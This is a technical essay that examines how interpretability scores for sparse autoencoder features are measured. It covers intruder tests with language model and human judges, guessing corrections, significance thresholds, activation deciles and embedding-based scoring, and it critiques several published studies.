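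Shuffling the excerpts in each trial keeps the judge's position bias from favouring particular features. Even a judge that always answers "5" would be right 20% of the time on average, whatever the feature. The bias also adds very little noise. If accuracy in the protein trials rose evenly from 28% in the first position to 40% in the last, position would account for less than 1% of the variance in whether an answer is right. Placing the intruder in each position equally often would remove that noise too. Not shuffling would be more serious, because always putting the intruder last would have raised the protein judge's accuracy from 34% to about 40%.

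### From answers to a score

Paulo and Belrose define a feature's score as the judge's accuracy averaged over deciles. If the judge answers $n_d$ trials from decile $d$ and gets $c_d$ of them right, the score is

$$a = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{c_d}{n_d}.$$

Each decile counts equally in the score, no matter how many trials it has. Suppose there are only two deciles, and the judge gets nine out of ten trials right on one and one out of five on the other. The average over deciles is 55%, although the judge was right in 67% of all trials. In the protein trials, the average over deciles equals the average over trials because every decile used has six trials. With only ten trials and a random decile for each, as in some of the human tests, three or four deciles would typically have no trials, so the score depends partly on which deciles were drawn.

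The number of trials also limits how precise a score can be. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language model tests, give the usual standard error of a proportion:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of trials. For a score of 50%, this is 16 percentage points with 10 trials, 7 with 50 and 5 with 100. Paulo and Belrose used 50 or 100 trials per feature for their language model judges, so those scores are two to three times as precise as most of the human ones.

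The formula is unreliable when there are few trials. If a person gets ten out of ten right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which gives a 95% range of 72% to 100% for ten out of ten and 24% to 76% for five out of ten. Both the formula and the Wilson interval treat the trials as independent, so they understate the uncertainty for rare features, whose trials reuse the same few excerpts.

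A judge that guesses will also sometimes do well by luck. The chance of five or more correct answers in ten trials is

$$\sum_{i=5}^{10}\binom{10}{i}(0.2)^i(0.8)^{10-i} \approx 0.033.$$

A judge that guessed on every trial would have a 3% chance of giving any one feature a score of at least 50%. In an SAE with 32,000 features, it would give about 1,000 of them such a score.

### Correcting for guessing

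An accuracy of 60% does not mean that the judge recognised the intruder in 60% of trials, because some of the correct answers will have been guesses. Suppose that the judge knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and picks one of the five excerpts at random in the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/5$, which rearranges to

$$k = \frac{a-0.2}{0.8}.$$

Correcting for lucky guesses lowers an accuracy of 60% to 50% and the human average of 64% to 55%. It lowers the protein judge's overall accuracy from 34.3% to 18%, which would mean that the judge recognised the intruder in fewer than one in five trials. Position bias in its guesses could then explain the order effect, if it chose the last window in about 27% of its guesses and the first in about 12%.

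The correction assumes that the judge either knows the answer or guesses at random, but judges often have partial knowledge. A judge that can always rule out two genuine excerpts and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, which gives $k = 0.17$ even though the judge never knew the answer. The result can also be negative when something misleads the judge into choosing the wrong excerpt, as "taxis" misled most people in the topic-model study. The correction doesn't change the order of the features, so it is most useful as a reminder that random guessing gives 20% accuracy, not zero.

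### Where to draw the line

Paulo and Belrose divide the scores into five bands of 20 points. In their preprint, they called features that scored 20% or less "clearly uninterpretable". In the conference version, they changed this to "probably uninterpretable just by looking at activating contexts", which is more accurate because a weak judge or a short excerpt can also produce a low score. Scores from 20% to 40% indicate a low degree of interpretability.

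This band begins exactly where guessing ends up on average, so it includes many features on which the judge only guessed:

| Trials per feature | Guessed features scoring above 20% and up to 40% | Lowest score that passes a 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 50 | 42% | 32% |
| 100 | 44% | 28% |

More trials do not solve the problem. They bring the scores of guessed features closer to 20%, but nearly half will still be slightly above it. With ten trials, the classification of a score of exactly 20% also matters. Such a score is uninterpretable according to the paper's text, but according to a figure caption only scores below 20% are. Under the caption's rule, the share of guessed features in the low band rises from 29% to 59%, because two out of ten is the most likely result of guessing.

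The opposite error is just as easy to make. A judge whose true accuracy on a feature is 30% will still score 20% or less in 38% of ten-trial tests. A score in the low band should therefore count as undecided unless a significance test shows that it differs from guessing.

Jedryszek and Crook's threshold of 0.5 is much stricter. Even for features with only 24 trials, the fewest in the study, a judge that guessed would reach it less than once in a thousand times. Of the 141 features, 17 (12%) reached it and so count as interpretable. Their code also records which features score better than guessing at the 5% significance level, and by that criterion 61 (43%) are interpretable.

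Chance cannot explain most of this gap, because only about seven of the 141 features would pass the 5% test if the judge guessed in every trial. The significance test checks only whether the judge did better than guessing, so with enough trials a feature with a true accuracy of 22% would pass. The bar is stricter and requires an accuracy of 0.5. After the guessing correction, that corresponds to identifying the answer without guessing in 37.5% of trials, so a feature can meet the bar even if the judge guesses in most trials. The bar also separates features that are hard to tell apart statistically. One feature linked to zinc binding scored 0.42 and failed, although it was only about one standard error below the bar. Publishing each feature's score and number of trials would let readers apply their own criterion.

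### What the test costs

The protein run took 5,640 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost $28.76 at Anthropic's half-price rate for batched requests. That is about half a cent per trial and 20 cents per feature, with an average of 40 trials per feature. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that testing all 2,048 features of their SAE would cost roughly $420. At the same price per trial, 100 trials on each feature of a 32,000-feature SAE would cost about $16,000. The cost for text would differ because the prompts and answers have different lengths.

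The judge's answers accounted for about two-thirds of the cost, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. A 16-token limit on answers would have cut the total to around $10. The cost also depends on which features are sampled, because the judge gives shorter answers for highly interpretable ones. Jedryszek and Crook first estimated the cost from a run on such features and underestimated the amount of output by a factor of 2.2. A pilot that includes unclear features gives a better estimate.

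Teams can run the judge on their own computers or through a paid service, and the PyPI page for the *Delphi* library describes how to do both. A small local model would save money, but Paulo and Belrose found that meaningful scores required a powerful model.

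## Do language model judges agree with people?

Ranking features by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on intruder trials gives much the same order as ranking them by people's accuracy. Paulo and Belrose found this by answering trials on 105 features themselves. The result is encouraging, but they were the only human judges, they had designed the test, and they answered few trials per feature. The language models they tested are also old by now.

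### What the human study found

The 105 features come from four SAEs, trained on layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 of SmolLM2 135M, with about 26 from each. Over 10 to 20 trials per feature, the human judges found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the excerpts came from the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 trials on each of the same features. The Spearman correlation between its scores and the human scores, which compares only how they rank the features, was 0.83. Paulo and Belrose note that this is higher than the agreement in earlier work on SAE features, although in that work people and the model were not doing exactly the same task.

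They also tried four other models and give Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves:

| Judge | Correlation with people, 2025 preprint | Correlation with people, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, is clearly the worst. It found the intruder in only 27% of trials, which implies, after correcting for guessing, that it recognised the intruder in fewer than one trial in ten. The other four models are harder to distinguish. Paulo and Belrose write that several strong models exceed 0.80, but only Claude does in their table.

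Paulo and Belrose ran a language model judge on SAE features from SmolLM2 and the much larger Gemma 2 9B, but people judged only the SmolLM2 features. If larger models have more abstract features, judges and people could agree less on the Gemma features.

### Two versions of the same study

In the July 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose had human scores for 56 features, about 14 per layer. Mean human accuracy was 65%, and the Spearman correlation between human and Claude scores was 0.85. If the later set of 105 features includes those 56, people averaged about 63% on the 49 new ones. The drop in correlation from 0.85 to 0.83 is too small to be meaningful, because the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 on 105 features is roughly 0.76 to 0.88.

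The later version's table of correlations between judges has some inconsistencies. Its caption still gives the number of features as 56, while the text gives 105. A correlation between two judges should be the same in either direction, but three pairs have two different values. Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ, for example, correlate at 0.89 in one cell and 0.80 in the other. In each of the three pairs, one value matches the preprint. The most likely explanation is that Paulo and Belrose updated the table by hand and missed the caption and a few cells.

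Another table in the 2026 version gives a correlation of 0.75 between human and language model scores but doesn't name the model. The corresponding figure in the preprint was 0.84, the same as Claude's. The new figure is close to the 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge may have changed. An appendix repeats the 0.75 but gives the number of features as 112. Anyone citing the correlation should therefore also name the judge.

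### How much agreement was possible?

Ten to twenty trials give only a rough estimate of how well people do on a feature, and this noise lowers the correlation with any judge. The usual formula for the effect is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m},$$

where $R_h$ is the reliability of the human scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between features, and $R_m$ is the same for the model.

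The published figures allow a rough estimate. If a third of the scores are above 80% and a seventh are below 30%, their standard deviation is probably around 26 points. With 15 trials per feature, chance alone contributes about 11 points, so $R_h$ is about $1-(11/26)^2 \approx 0.82$. For a model with 100 trials per feature, $R_m$ is about 0.97. A judge whose true accuracy matched people's on every feature would then reach a correlation of only about 0.9.

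Claude's 0.83 is therefore close to the maximum, and its correlation with perfectly measured human scores would be a little over 0.9. Claude and QwQ correlate with each other at 0.90. The same correction accounts for most of the gap between this figure and Claude's 0.83, because the models answered many more trials than the people did, so the gap is little evidence that models share habits that people lack.

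Human and model scores can be highly correlated without being interchangeable. A judge that scored exactly 20 points below people on every feature would correlate perfectly with them. Claude scored lower than people on most features, so a cut-off that suits human scores will reject too many features when applied to Claude's. Using the model to compare features or whole SAEs is safer.

### Agreement between the two labellers

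Agreement between people limits how closely a model can be expected to agree with them. Paulo and Belrose measured both kinds of agreement on 40 features, with three to five trials each. The two human labellers' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one labeller's and 0.69 with the other's.

The correlation of 0.87 between the two labellers is surprisingly high for so few trials. With four trials, a feature can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and chance contributes about 21 points to the standard deviation. If the 40 features varied as much as the 105 did, the scores of two equally able people who answered different trials would have a correlation of only about 0.6. Perhaps both labellers answered the same trials, so an especially hard trial would have lowered both scores. Or perhaps most of the 40 features were either very clear or impossible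 to interpret. Neither version of the paper settles this, and the 0.87 can't serve as a general estimate of how closely people agree.

Claude apparently judged more like one of the two people than the other, given the gap between 0.86 and 0.69. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap when the two people agreed so closely with each other, although the scores are too coarse for an exact test. According to the author contributions statement, Paulo performed the experiments and Belrose did some of the intruder tests, so one person may have supplied most of the human answers in the main study. With a different person, the main correlation might have been noticeably lower or higher.

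Both labellers had also designed the test and already published work on SAE features. They are therefore good judges of whether an expert can interpret a feature, but their results don't show how well an ordinary careful reader would do. The older studies of topic models and word embeddings paid online workers, who had no stake in the result.

### Equal scores can hide different answers

The correlations compare a judge's average on each feature with a person's average, so they don't measure whether the two succeed on the same trials. If a person and a model each get six of the same ten trials right on the units-of-measurement feature, they may have solved the same six or have as few as two correct answers in common. Paulo and Belrose report no trial-by-trial comparison of answers.

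People and a language model judge can agree on nearly every prediction but less closely on the features' scores. In *C2R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, three people repeated the work of a judge, GPT-5-mini, on 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. Each person made 450 predictions about where the features were active. Their predictions matched the model's in 97.3% of cases, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. This can happen if most excerpts are easy, because a feature's score then depends on the few hard ones. In an intruder test, the opposite can happen, and scores can be highly correlated despite only modest agreement on individual trials.

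A person and a model may pick the same excerpt for different reasons. In the invented trial with the vaccine and the pipe, for example, one may have relied on the units and the other on the numerals. The correlations are good evidence that a model can replace people in ranking features, but weak evidence that it uses the same patterns as people to pick the excerpts.

### Do models see patterns that people miss?

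Paulo and Belrose regard it as good news that people mostly scored higher than Claude, because it suggests that language models are not picking up convoluted patterns that people cannot find. If models relied heavily on such patterns, one would expect them to outscore people on many features.

The argument holds for the typical feature but not for every feature or trial. If a person solves eight trials out of ten and a model solves five, the model's five could still include both trials the person missed. A model might use a hidden pattern in some trials and fail easy ones because it has to answer with only a number. People can also learn a feature over several trials, which could mask the effect.

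A more direct test would look for features on which the model scores far above people. With 15 human trials and 50 model trials per feature, a gap of less than about 28 points could easily be chance, so researchers would have to collect more human answers on the features with the largest gaps. They would then give people more time on the trials that only the model had solved, to see whether they could find the pattern.

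Machines can beat people at this kind of task. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of people on neurons from image classifiers. Participants saw three sets of ten images. Two sets contained images that strongly activate one neuron, and the third contained images that strongly activate another. Participants picked the odd set correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

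The machine judge in that study compared images numerically, without reading instructions or reasoning. A foundation model, a large model trained on images for general use, converted each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the lists within each set. They treated the two sets with the most similar averages as the pair and the third as the odd one out. This rule was right more than 97% of the time.

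Dreyer and colleagues suggest that foundation models might perceive such differences better than people, but they caution that their participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who often hurry through surveys to earn more. The study offered bonuses for accuracy and excluded people who did badly or whose stated confidence made little sense, which left 59 of 108 sets of answers. Without these exclusions, the average would presumably have been lower than 85.6%. If the remaining errors came from haste, the rule did better than people because it was consistent, and a careful person could have seen everything it used.

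People outscored language models in the study where the human judges had designed the test, but scored below them in the study where the judges were paid workers in a hurry. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since one uses text and the other uses sets of strongly activating images. Still, the contrast is reason to doubt that a model scoring below people shows anything about models in general.

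### Newer judges

All five models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025. No published study appears to compare people with a more recent judge on intruder trials for SAE features. Jedryszek and Crook used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, but no person judged their 141 protein features, and they say human assessment is still needed.

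The existing human checks for recent systems, such as GPT-5-mini in *C2R*, concern written descriptions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers experienced with SAEs rated how plausible the written interpretations of 40 features were. One researcher agreed with the automated score on whether the interpretation passed for 38 features, and the other for 37. This doesn't validate an intruder judge, but the design is better in that neither researcher could see the automated scores or the other's ratings, and the sample deliberately included features with low, middling and high scores.

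The missing check matters more as models improve. A stronger judge will probably make fewer careless mistakes, which should bring its scores closer to people's. It could also start to find patterns that people cannot, which would raise its scores above theirs on some features. Average accuracy can't distinguish these two effects.

To check a new judge, two people from outside the research team would need only about 17 hours each to answer 20 trials per feature on 100 features, at half a minute per trial. The model should answer the same trials, so that the researchers can compare individual answers as well as scores.

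## What does accuracy across activation deciles show?

When the activating examples come from a feature's highest deciles, people find the intruder in 78% of trials, compared with 64% overall. Accuracy drops by up to 20 points towards the lowest decile but stays well above the 20% expected from guessing. Weak activations are therefore harder to interpret than strong ones, but they are not random. A second experiment, in which the intruder also activates the feature, suggests that features often respond to a broader range of text when they are weakly active.

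### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The quickest way to inspect a feature is to read the excerpts on which it is most active, but these can make it look more specific than it is. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example. A language model given only a feature's strongest examples described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When the model was given examples of all activation strengths, its description also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television series "Buffy". A scorer using the broader description was right 93% of the time about whether an excerpt activated the feature, compared with 74% for the narrower one.

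Weak examples are often loosely related to the strong ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature from a model that sorts news by topic. Its strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones mention troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported by Israeli media and a threat from Pakistan. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where one feature is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and less active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

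Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why features become less specific as their activation weakens. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, or overlapping patterns might interfere. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that matters mainly for weak examples. They are not too concerned about very weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

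This early evidence came largely from scores based on descriptions. For example, EleutherAI reported in a July 2024 blog post that weak activations were harder to predict from a feature's description, especially in SAEs with fewer features. It is hard to tell from such scores alone whether the weak examples are incoherent or the description just fits them badly.

Weak examples can also follow a pattern that is hard to see. In another case from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, examples of all strengths led to a vague description about prepositions, articles and quantities, with a detection accuracy of only 54%. The strongest examples led to a description about food, with an accuracy of 89%. If the paper scored this feature like its others, on 100 activating examples spread evenly over the deciles and 100 non-activating ones, the scorer made 22 errors using the food description.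 Even if all 22 were among the 50 activating examples from the weaker half, the scorer labelled the other 28 correctly. Many of the weak examples were therefore about food too, though the description based on examples of all strengths missed this. A judge who sees only four weak examples in an intruder trial could miss such a pattern just as easily.

### From the strongest decile to the weakest

Paulo and Belrose measured accuracy by decile on 105 features with people as judges and on 1,800 features with Llama 3.1 70B. The 20-point drop is the largest difference they report. If human accuracy falls by that much, people find the intruder in about 58% of trials in the lowest decile. After correcting for guessing, they recognise it in about 48% of those trials, compared with 73% in the highest deciles.

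An even decline from 78% to 58% would give an average of 68%, but the overall human mean is 64%, so accuracy probably falls quickly below the top deciles and then levels off. With about 15 trials per feature, each decile has roughly 160 human trials and a standard error of about 4 points, so the overall drop is clear but differences between neighbouring deciles are not. Paulo and Belrose's preprint, which covered only 56 features, gives the same 78%, so they may not have recalculated the figure for the larger set.

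A bad description cannot explain this drop, but the other reasons that Templeton and colleagues suggest still could. The marks could also make the drop look larger than it is. If strong examples tend to have longer runs of active tokens, the intruder's scattered marks will stand out more in the high deciles.

The SAEs in this study keep only the 32 largest values on each token, so even the weakest activations tested were among the top 32 on their token. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* keep every positive value, however small. Templeton and colleagues note that rounding small activations to zero can make a feature's weak activations more specific without much loss in reconstruction. An intruder test on an SAE that keeps every positive value might therefore show a steeper drop in accuracy toward the weakest deciles.

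### Which features lose accuracy

Accuracy drops least for the features with the highest overall scores. Paulo and Belrose sorted features into five bands by overall score and plotted accuracy by decile for each band. Features in the top band, with overall scores of 80% or more, stay above 75% even in the lowest deciles, while accuracy falls more steeply in the other bands. Paulo and Belrose conclude that, at least for the best features, weak activations can carry information about what the feature does.

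Part of this result follows from the sorting, because a feature's overall score is the average of its decile scores. A feature that averages 90% cannot score badly in many deciles. Even if the judge is always right in the top seven, it must average 67% in the bottom three. Sorting the features by their accuracy in the strong deciles only, and then measuring their accuracy in the weak deciles, would avoid this problem. It would also be more useful, because it would show whether a feature that looks clear from its strongest examples can be trusted when it is weakly active.

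Two features from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* show that weak activations can be much more specific in one feature than in another. Feature 1242 responds mainly to the amino acid leucine and feature 484 to glutamine. At a threshold of 15% of its maximum activation, each feature is active on about half of all occurrences of its amino acid. But leucine accounts for 67% of the residues on which feature 1242 is active at that threshold, while glutamine accounts for only 8% of those for feature 484. Glutamine makes up about 4% of all residues in the data, so feature 484's weaker activations are barely specific to it. Of the 17 features that passed the intruder test, feature 1242 had the third-highest score and feature 484 the lowest.

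### What the average hides

Suppose the judge finds the intruder 60% of the time in every decile of feature A. On feature B, the judge is always right in the five strongest deciles and guesses in the five weakest. Feature B's score is

$$\frac{5\times 100\% + 5\times 20\%}{10} = 60\%,$$

the same as feature A's. Yet a researcher could make feature B perfectly clear by ignoring every activation below its median, while no threshold would improve feature A.

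The average also gives weak examples as much weight as strong ones. This makes sense for someone who wants to know what a feature means whenever it is active, but strong examples should probably count for more if the main interest is the feature's effect on the model. For example, if the five strongest deciles contained 80% of feature B's total activation, weighting the deciles by activation would raise its score to 84%, while feature A's would stay at 60%.

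In the protein study, averaging over deciles seems to have lowered the scores of some features that are precise when strongly active. Jedryszek and Crook looked at 25 features that fire mainly on a single amino acid. The judge tended to do better on features that fire on a larger share of that amino acid's occurrences (a rank correlation of 0.77), although the trials don't test how many occurrences a feature misses. They attribute part of this correlation to using windows from all the deciles, because features that cover more of their amino acid also look more consistent in those windows. A feature for zinc-binding sites, for example, may be precise when strongly active but score lower because its weaker activations are scattered over other residues.

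Publishing accuracy by decile would reveal such cases, but it takes more trials than publishing an average. With 100 trials on a feature, each decile has ten, and the standard error of its accuracy can be as high as 16 points. Comparing the stronger five deciles with the weaker five is more realistic. With 50 trials in each half, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points, which is small enough to tell feature A from feature B but too large to detect a 20-point drop reliably. People answered only one or two trials per decile on each feature, too few to show how accuracy varies across deciles for individual features.

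The judge never compares strong examples with weak ones, so a feature could score well in every decile even if its meaning changes with strength. The feature for "buffer" and "Buffy" might do so, because a judge could recognise the weak examples by the letters "buff" alone.

### Taking the intruder from another decile

To compare activation strengths directly, Paulo and Belrose changed the test so that all five excerpts activate the same feature. Four come from one decile, called the majority decile, and the intruder comes from another. Llama 3.1 70B judged these trials for 3,700 features.

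The expected result depends on what the activation strength represents. If a feature has a single meaning and is binary, so that the concept is either present or absent, examples from different deciles should look much the same, and the judge would be right about 20% of the time for any pair of deciles. If a feature is graded, meaning it represents a quantity such as how angry a sentence is, neighbouring deciles would be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. The results should also be symmetric, because a furious sentence among mildly annoyed ones stands out about as much as the reverse.

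Paulo and Belrose discuss these two cases. A feature could also have a narrow meaning when strongly active and a broader one when weakly active, and its results would then be lopsided. One of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weaker examples, perhaps about a monument, would stand out among four mentions of the bridge. But a mention of the bridge would not stand out among four assorted landmarks. The averages for Llama match this pattern best:

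| Kind of feature | Weak intruder, strong majority | Strong intruder, weak majority |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, one meaning | about 20% | about 20% |
| Graded, one meaning | well above 20% | well above 20% |
| Narrow when strong, broad when weak | well above 20% | about 20% or less |
| Llama's average over 3,700 features | 51% | about 13% |

Accuracy was highest, at 51%, for the most extreme pair of deciles, with the majority of examples from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. When the majority came from a low decile, Llama was essentially never better than chance, whichever decile the intruder came from. Greater distance between the deciles consistently made the intruder easier to find only when the majority was among the strongest examples. Paulo and Belrose therefore see no clear evidence of perfectly graded features, though they think some probably exist.

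Llama did worse on these trials than on ordinary intruder trials. Its 51% accuracy, corrected for guessing, implies that it recognised the weakest example among the strongest in only about 39% of trials. If weak activations were pure noise, a weak example should be about as easy to spot as an unrelated excerpt. The lower accuracy therefore suggests that weak examples resemble the strong ones, although some of the gap may come from the decoy marks, which can make an ordinary intruder easier to find.

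In the ordinary trials, judges do better than chance at picking out an unrelated excerpt from among four weak examples, so the weak examples must have something in common. A strong example does not stand out from the same group, presumably because it shares whatever they have in common. We would expect both results if the strong examples were the most typical members of a broader category. But these are averages over thousands of features, and individual features may behave quite differently.

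### Are most features neither binary nor monosemantic?

Paulo and Belrose rule out the possibility that most features are both binary and monosemantic, because Llama's accuracy is far above chance for many pairs of deciles. A feature could still be binary with several meanings, or graded with a single meaning.

Even this narrower conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the averages. Suppose a share $p$ of the features are both binary and monosemantic, so that the judge is right 20% of the time on them, and let $a$ be its accuracy on the rest. For the most extreme pair of deciles,

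$$0.2p + a(1-p) = 0.51.$$

If the judge were always right on the remaining features, $p$ could be as high as 61%. $p$ is below one half only if $a$ is below 82%. That seems likely, since even people averaged only 78% in the highest deciles with unrelated intruders, and Llama was less accurate with intruders from another decile than with unrelated ones. So the conclusion is probably right about the numbers, and per-feature accuracy would settle it. Fifty trials with a weak intruder and fifty with a strong one would distinguish clear cases of the three patterns in the table.

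A visible difference between deciles may not mean a difference in meaning. A feature for units of measurement could be most active on "kg" and least active on "days" while still representing only whether a unit is present. The judge would easily spot one "days" among four examples of "kg", so the feature would fail the test for a binary feature even though its meaning was the same in both deciles. The prediction of 20% accuracy assumes that activation strength is unrelated to anything the judge can see, including the choice of word.

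Some evidence suggests that the word matters. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose also compared deciles using a small text embedding model, which represents each excerpt as a list of numbers so that excerpts can be compared for similarity. This method could barely distinguish most deciles. The main exception was the highest decile. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the active tokens reveal a lot about the decile, while the surrounding text is similar across deciles. The embedding model is not very sensitive to the active tokens, so it would miss such differences.

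If strong and weak examples differ in how many tokens are active, the number of marks may be another clue, as it was in the protein trials. Paulo and Belrose do not report checking for this. Using only examples with the same number of active tokens would rule it out.

### Why would a judge do worse than guessing?

Llama's accuracy of about 13% for strong intruders among weak examples is too far below 20% to be sampling error, since the standard error would be less than one point even with a single trial per feature. Something must be leading the judge away from the intruder. Paulo and Belrose note the result as interesting but do not explain it, so what follows is conjecture.

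One possibility is that the strong intruder looks like the best example of whatever the five excerpts have in common. Four weak examples of the Golden Gate Bridge feature might mention a bridge in another city, a museum, an Egyptian pyramid and a San Francisco park, while the intruder mentions the Golden Gate Bridge itself. Because the intruder is a bridge, a landmark and a place in San Francisco, it resembles most of the others, and a judge would probably choose the pyramid instead. If the judge ruled out the strong intruder for this reason in 35% of trials and guessed at random in the rest, its accuracy would be 13%.

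The instructions could have a similar effect. If Llama saw the same solved examples as in the ordinary test, it had learned to look for an excerpt that does not activate the feature at all. Weak examples resemble such an excerpt more than strong ones do. A judge that favoured the least convincing example would do well when the intruder was weak and the others strong, but worse than chance when the intruder was strong and the others weak.

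Paulo and Belrose could test this by telling the judge that all five excerpts activate the feature and asking which one activates it more or less strongly than the others. If the original instructions caused the low accuracy, accuracy for strong intruders should rise to at least 20%. If it stayed near 13%, the more likely explanation would be that strong examples look typical even among weak ones. The judge's wrong answers would also help distinguish both explanations from random guessing, which would spread errors evenly, whereas both explanations predict that the judge repeatedly picks the same few atypical weak examples.

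## How do intruder scores compare with other measures?

A feature's fuzzing score predicts people's accuracy on its intruder trials about as well as a language model's intruder score does, even though fuzzing depends on a written description of the feature. Detection, which also depends on a description, is a much weaker predictor. Paulo and Belrose found this by scoring the same SmolLM2 features in several ways, including a second method of their own that uses neither a description nor a large language model.

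### Example embedding scoring

Small language models are poor judges of intruder trials, so Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a text embedding model, which represents each excerpt as a list of numbers. This method, called example embedding scoring, checks whether the embeddings of a feature's activating examples are closer to each other than to those of other excerpts.

For each feature, they take a set $E^+$ of activating examples, all from one decile, and an equally large set $E^-$ of random non-activating excerpts. They then take one more excerpt of each kind, the positive query $q^+$ and the negative query $q^-$. With $N$ excerpts in each set, they compute

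$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q^+,e)-\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q^+,e)\right)$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q^-,e)-\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q^-,e)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each formula gives the query's mean similarity to its own class minus its mean similarity to the other class.

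Suppose the feature is the one for units of measurement and each set has two excerpts. The positive query, "2 g of sand", has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the activating excerpts and 0.3 and 0.1 to the non-activating ones, so $\Delta_+ = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. The negative query, "the dog was walking", has similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 to the non-activating excerpts and 0.3 and 0.1 to the activating ones, so $\Delta_- = 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. Both values are positive, so both queries are closer to their own class.

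Paulo and Belrose repeat this with different sets and queries and combine the results into an AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes. They do not spell out this step, but the natural way is to score each query by how much closer it is to the activating examples than to the others. That score is $\Delta_+$ for a positive query and $-\Delta_-$ for a negative one. The AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen positive query scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If three positive queries score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and three negative ones score −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, the positive query scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

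With this method, as in the intruder test, strong activations are easier to distinguish from unrelated text than weak activations are. But the method treats its two classes alike, so comparing strong and weak examples gives the same result in either order. It therefore could not have shown that a weak example stands out among strong ones while a strong example does not stand out among weak ones.

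### Fine-tuning the embedding model

Ordinary embedding models do badly at this task. In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose used one with 22 million parameters, and its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder accuracy. They attributed this to the model's small size and the double angle brackets around the active tokens. An embedding model that wasn't trained on this use of brackets hasn't learned to give extra weight to the words inside them, so it represents the excerpt as a whole. Two recipes will get similar embeddings even if the feature is active on "grams" in one and inactive throughout the other.

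The later results suggest that the marks were the main problem. For the conference version, Paulo and Belrose switched to a model with 400 million parameters. Without further training, its correlation with human accuracy was 0.42, no better than before. After they fine-tuned it, the correlation rose to 0.78.

The training data came from about 300 features of a different network, a transcoder trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. For each feature, Paulo and Belrose made 100 sets, each with nine activating examples, nine non-activating examples, and one query of each kind. Training made each query more similar to a matching example than to everything else in the batch. The training used no human answers, so the higher correlation with people did not come from fitting the model to those answers.

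Descriptions still influenced the training, because Paulo and Belrose kept only features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The tuned model therefore learned from features that are easy to describe, and it may do worse on features that people recognise but cannot put into words. Its scores now correlate most strongly with fuzzing scores, at 0.87, up from 0.50 before tuning. Their correlation with detection scores fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

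### Which scores agree?

The SmolLM2 comparison covers the 105 features that people judged, with 100 prompts per feature for each automatic method. Paulo and Belrose also compared the automatic methods on 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and 230 features of another Pythia-160M transcoder, but they had no human scores for these. The table gives Pearson correlations:

| Score | With human intruder accuracy, SmolLM2 | With model intruder accuracy, SmolLM2 | With model intruder accuracy, Gemma 2 9B | With model intruder accuracy, Pythia-160M |
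|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, language model | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| Example embedding, tuned | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

With 105 features, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.68 to 0.84, so the first three scores are tied in their agreement with people. Detection agrees with them clearly less well, with an interval of about 0.32 to 0.62. The paper's conclusion still states that example embedding agrees with people less well than a language model's intruder scores do. That was true of the preprint's figures, but the new figures don't support it.

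The tie between the intruder test and fuzzing also depends on the intruder judge, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83 on the same number of features. A good judge may give the intruder test a small advantage, but 105 features are too few to be sure.

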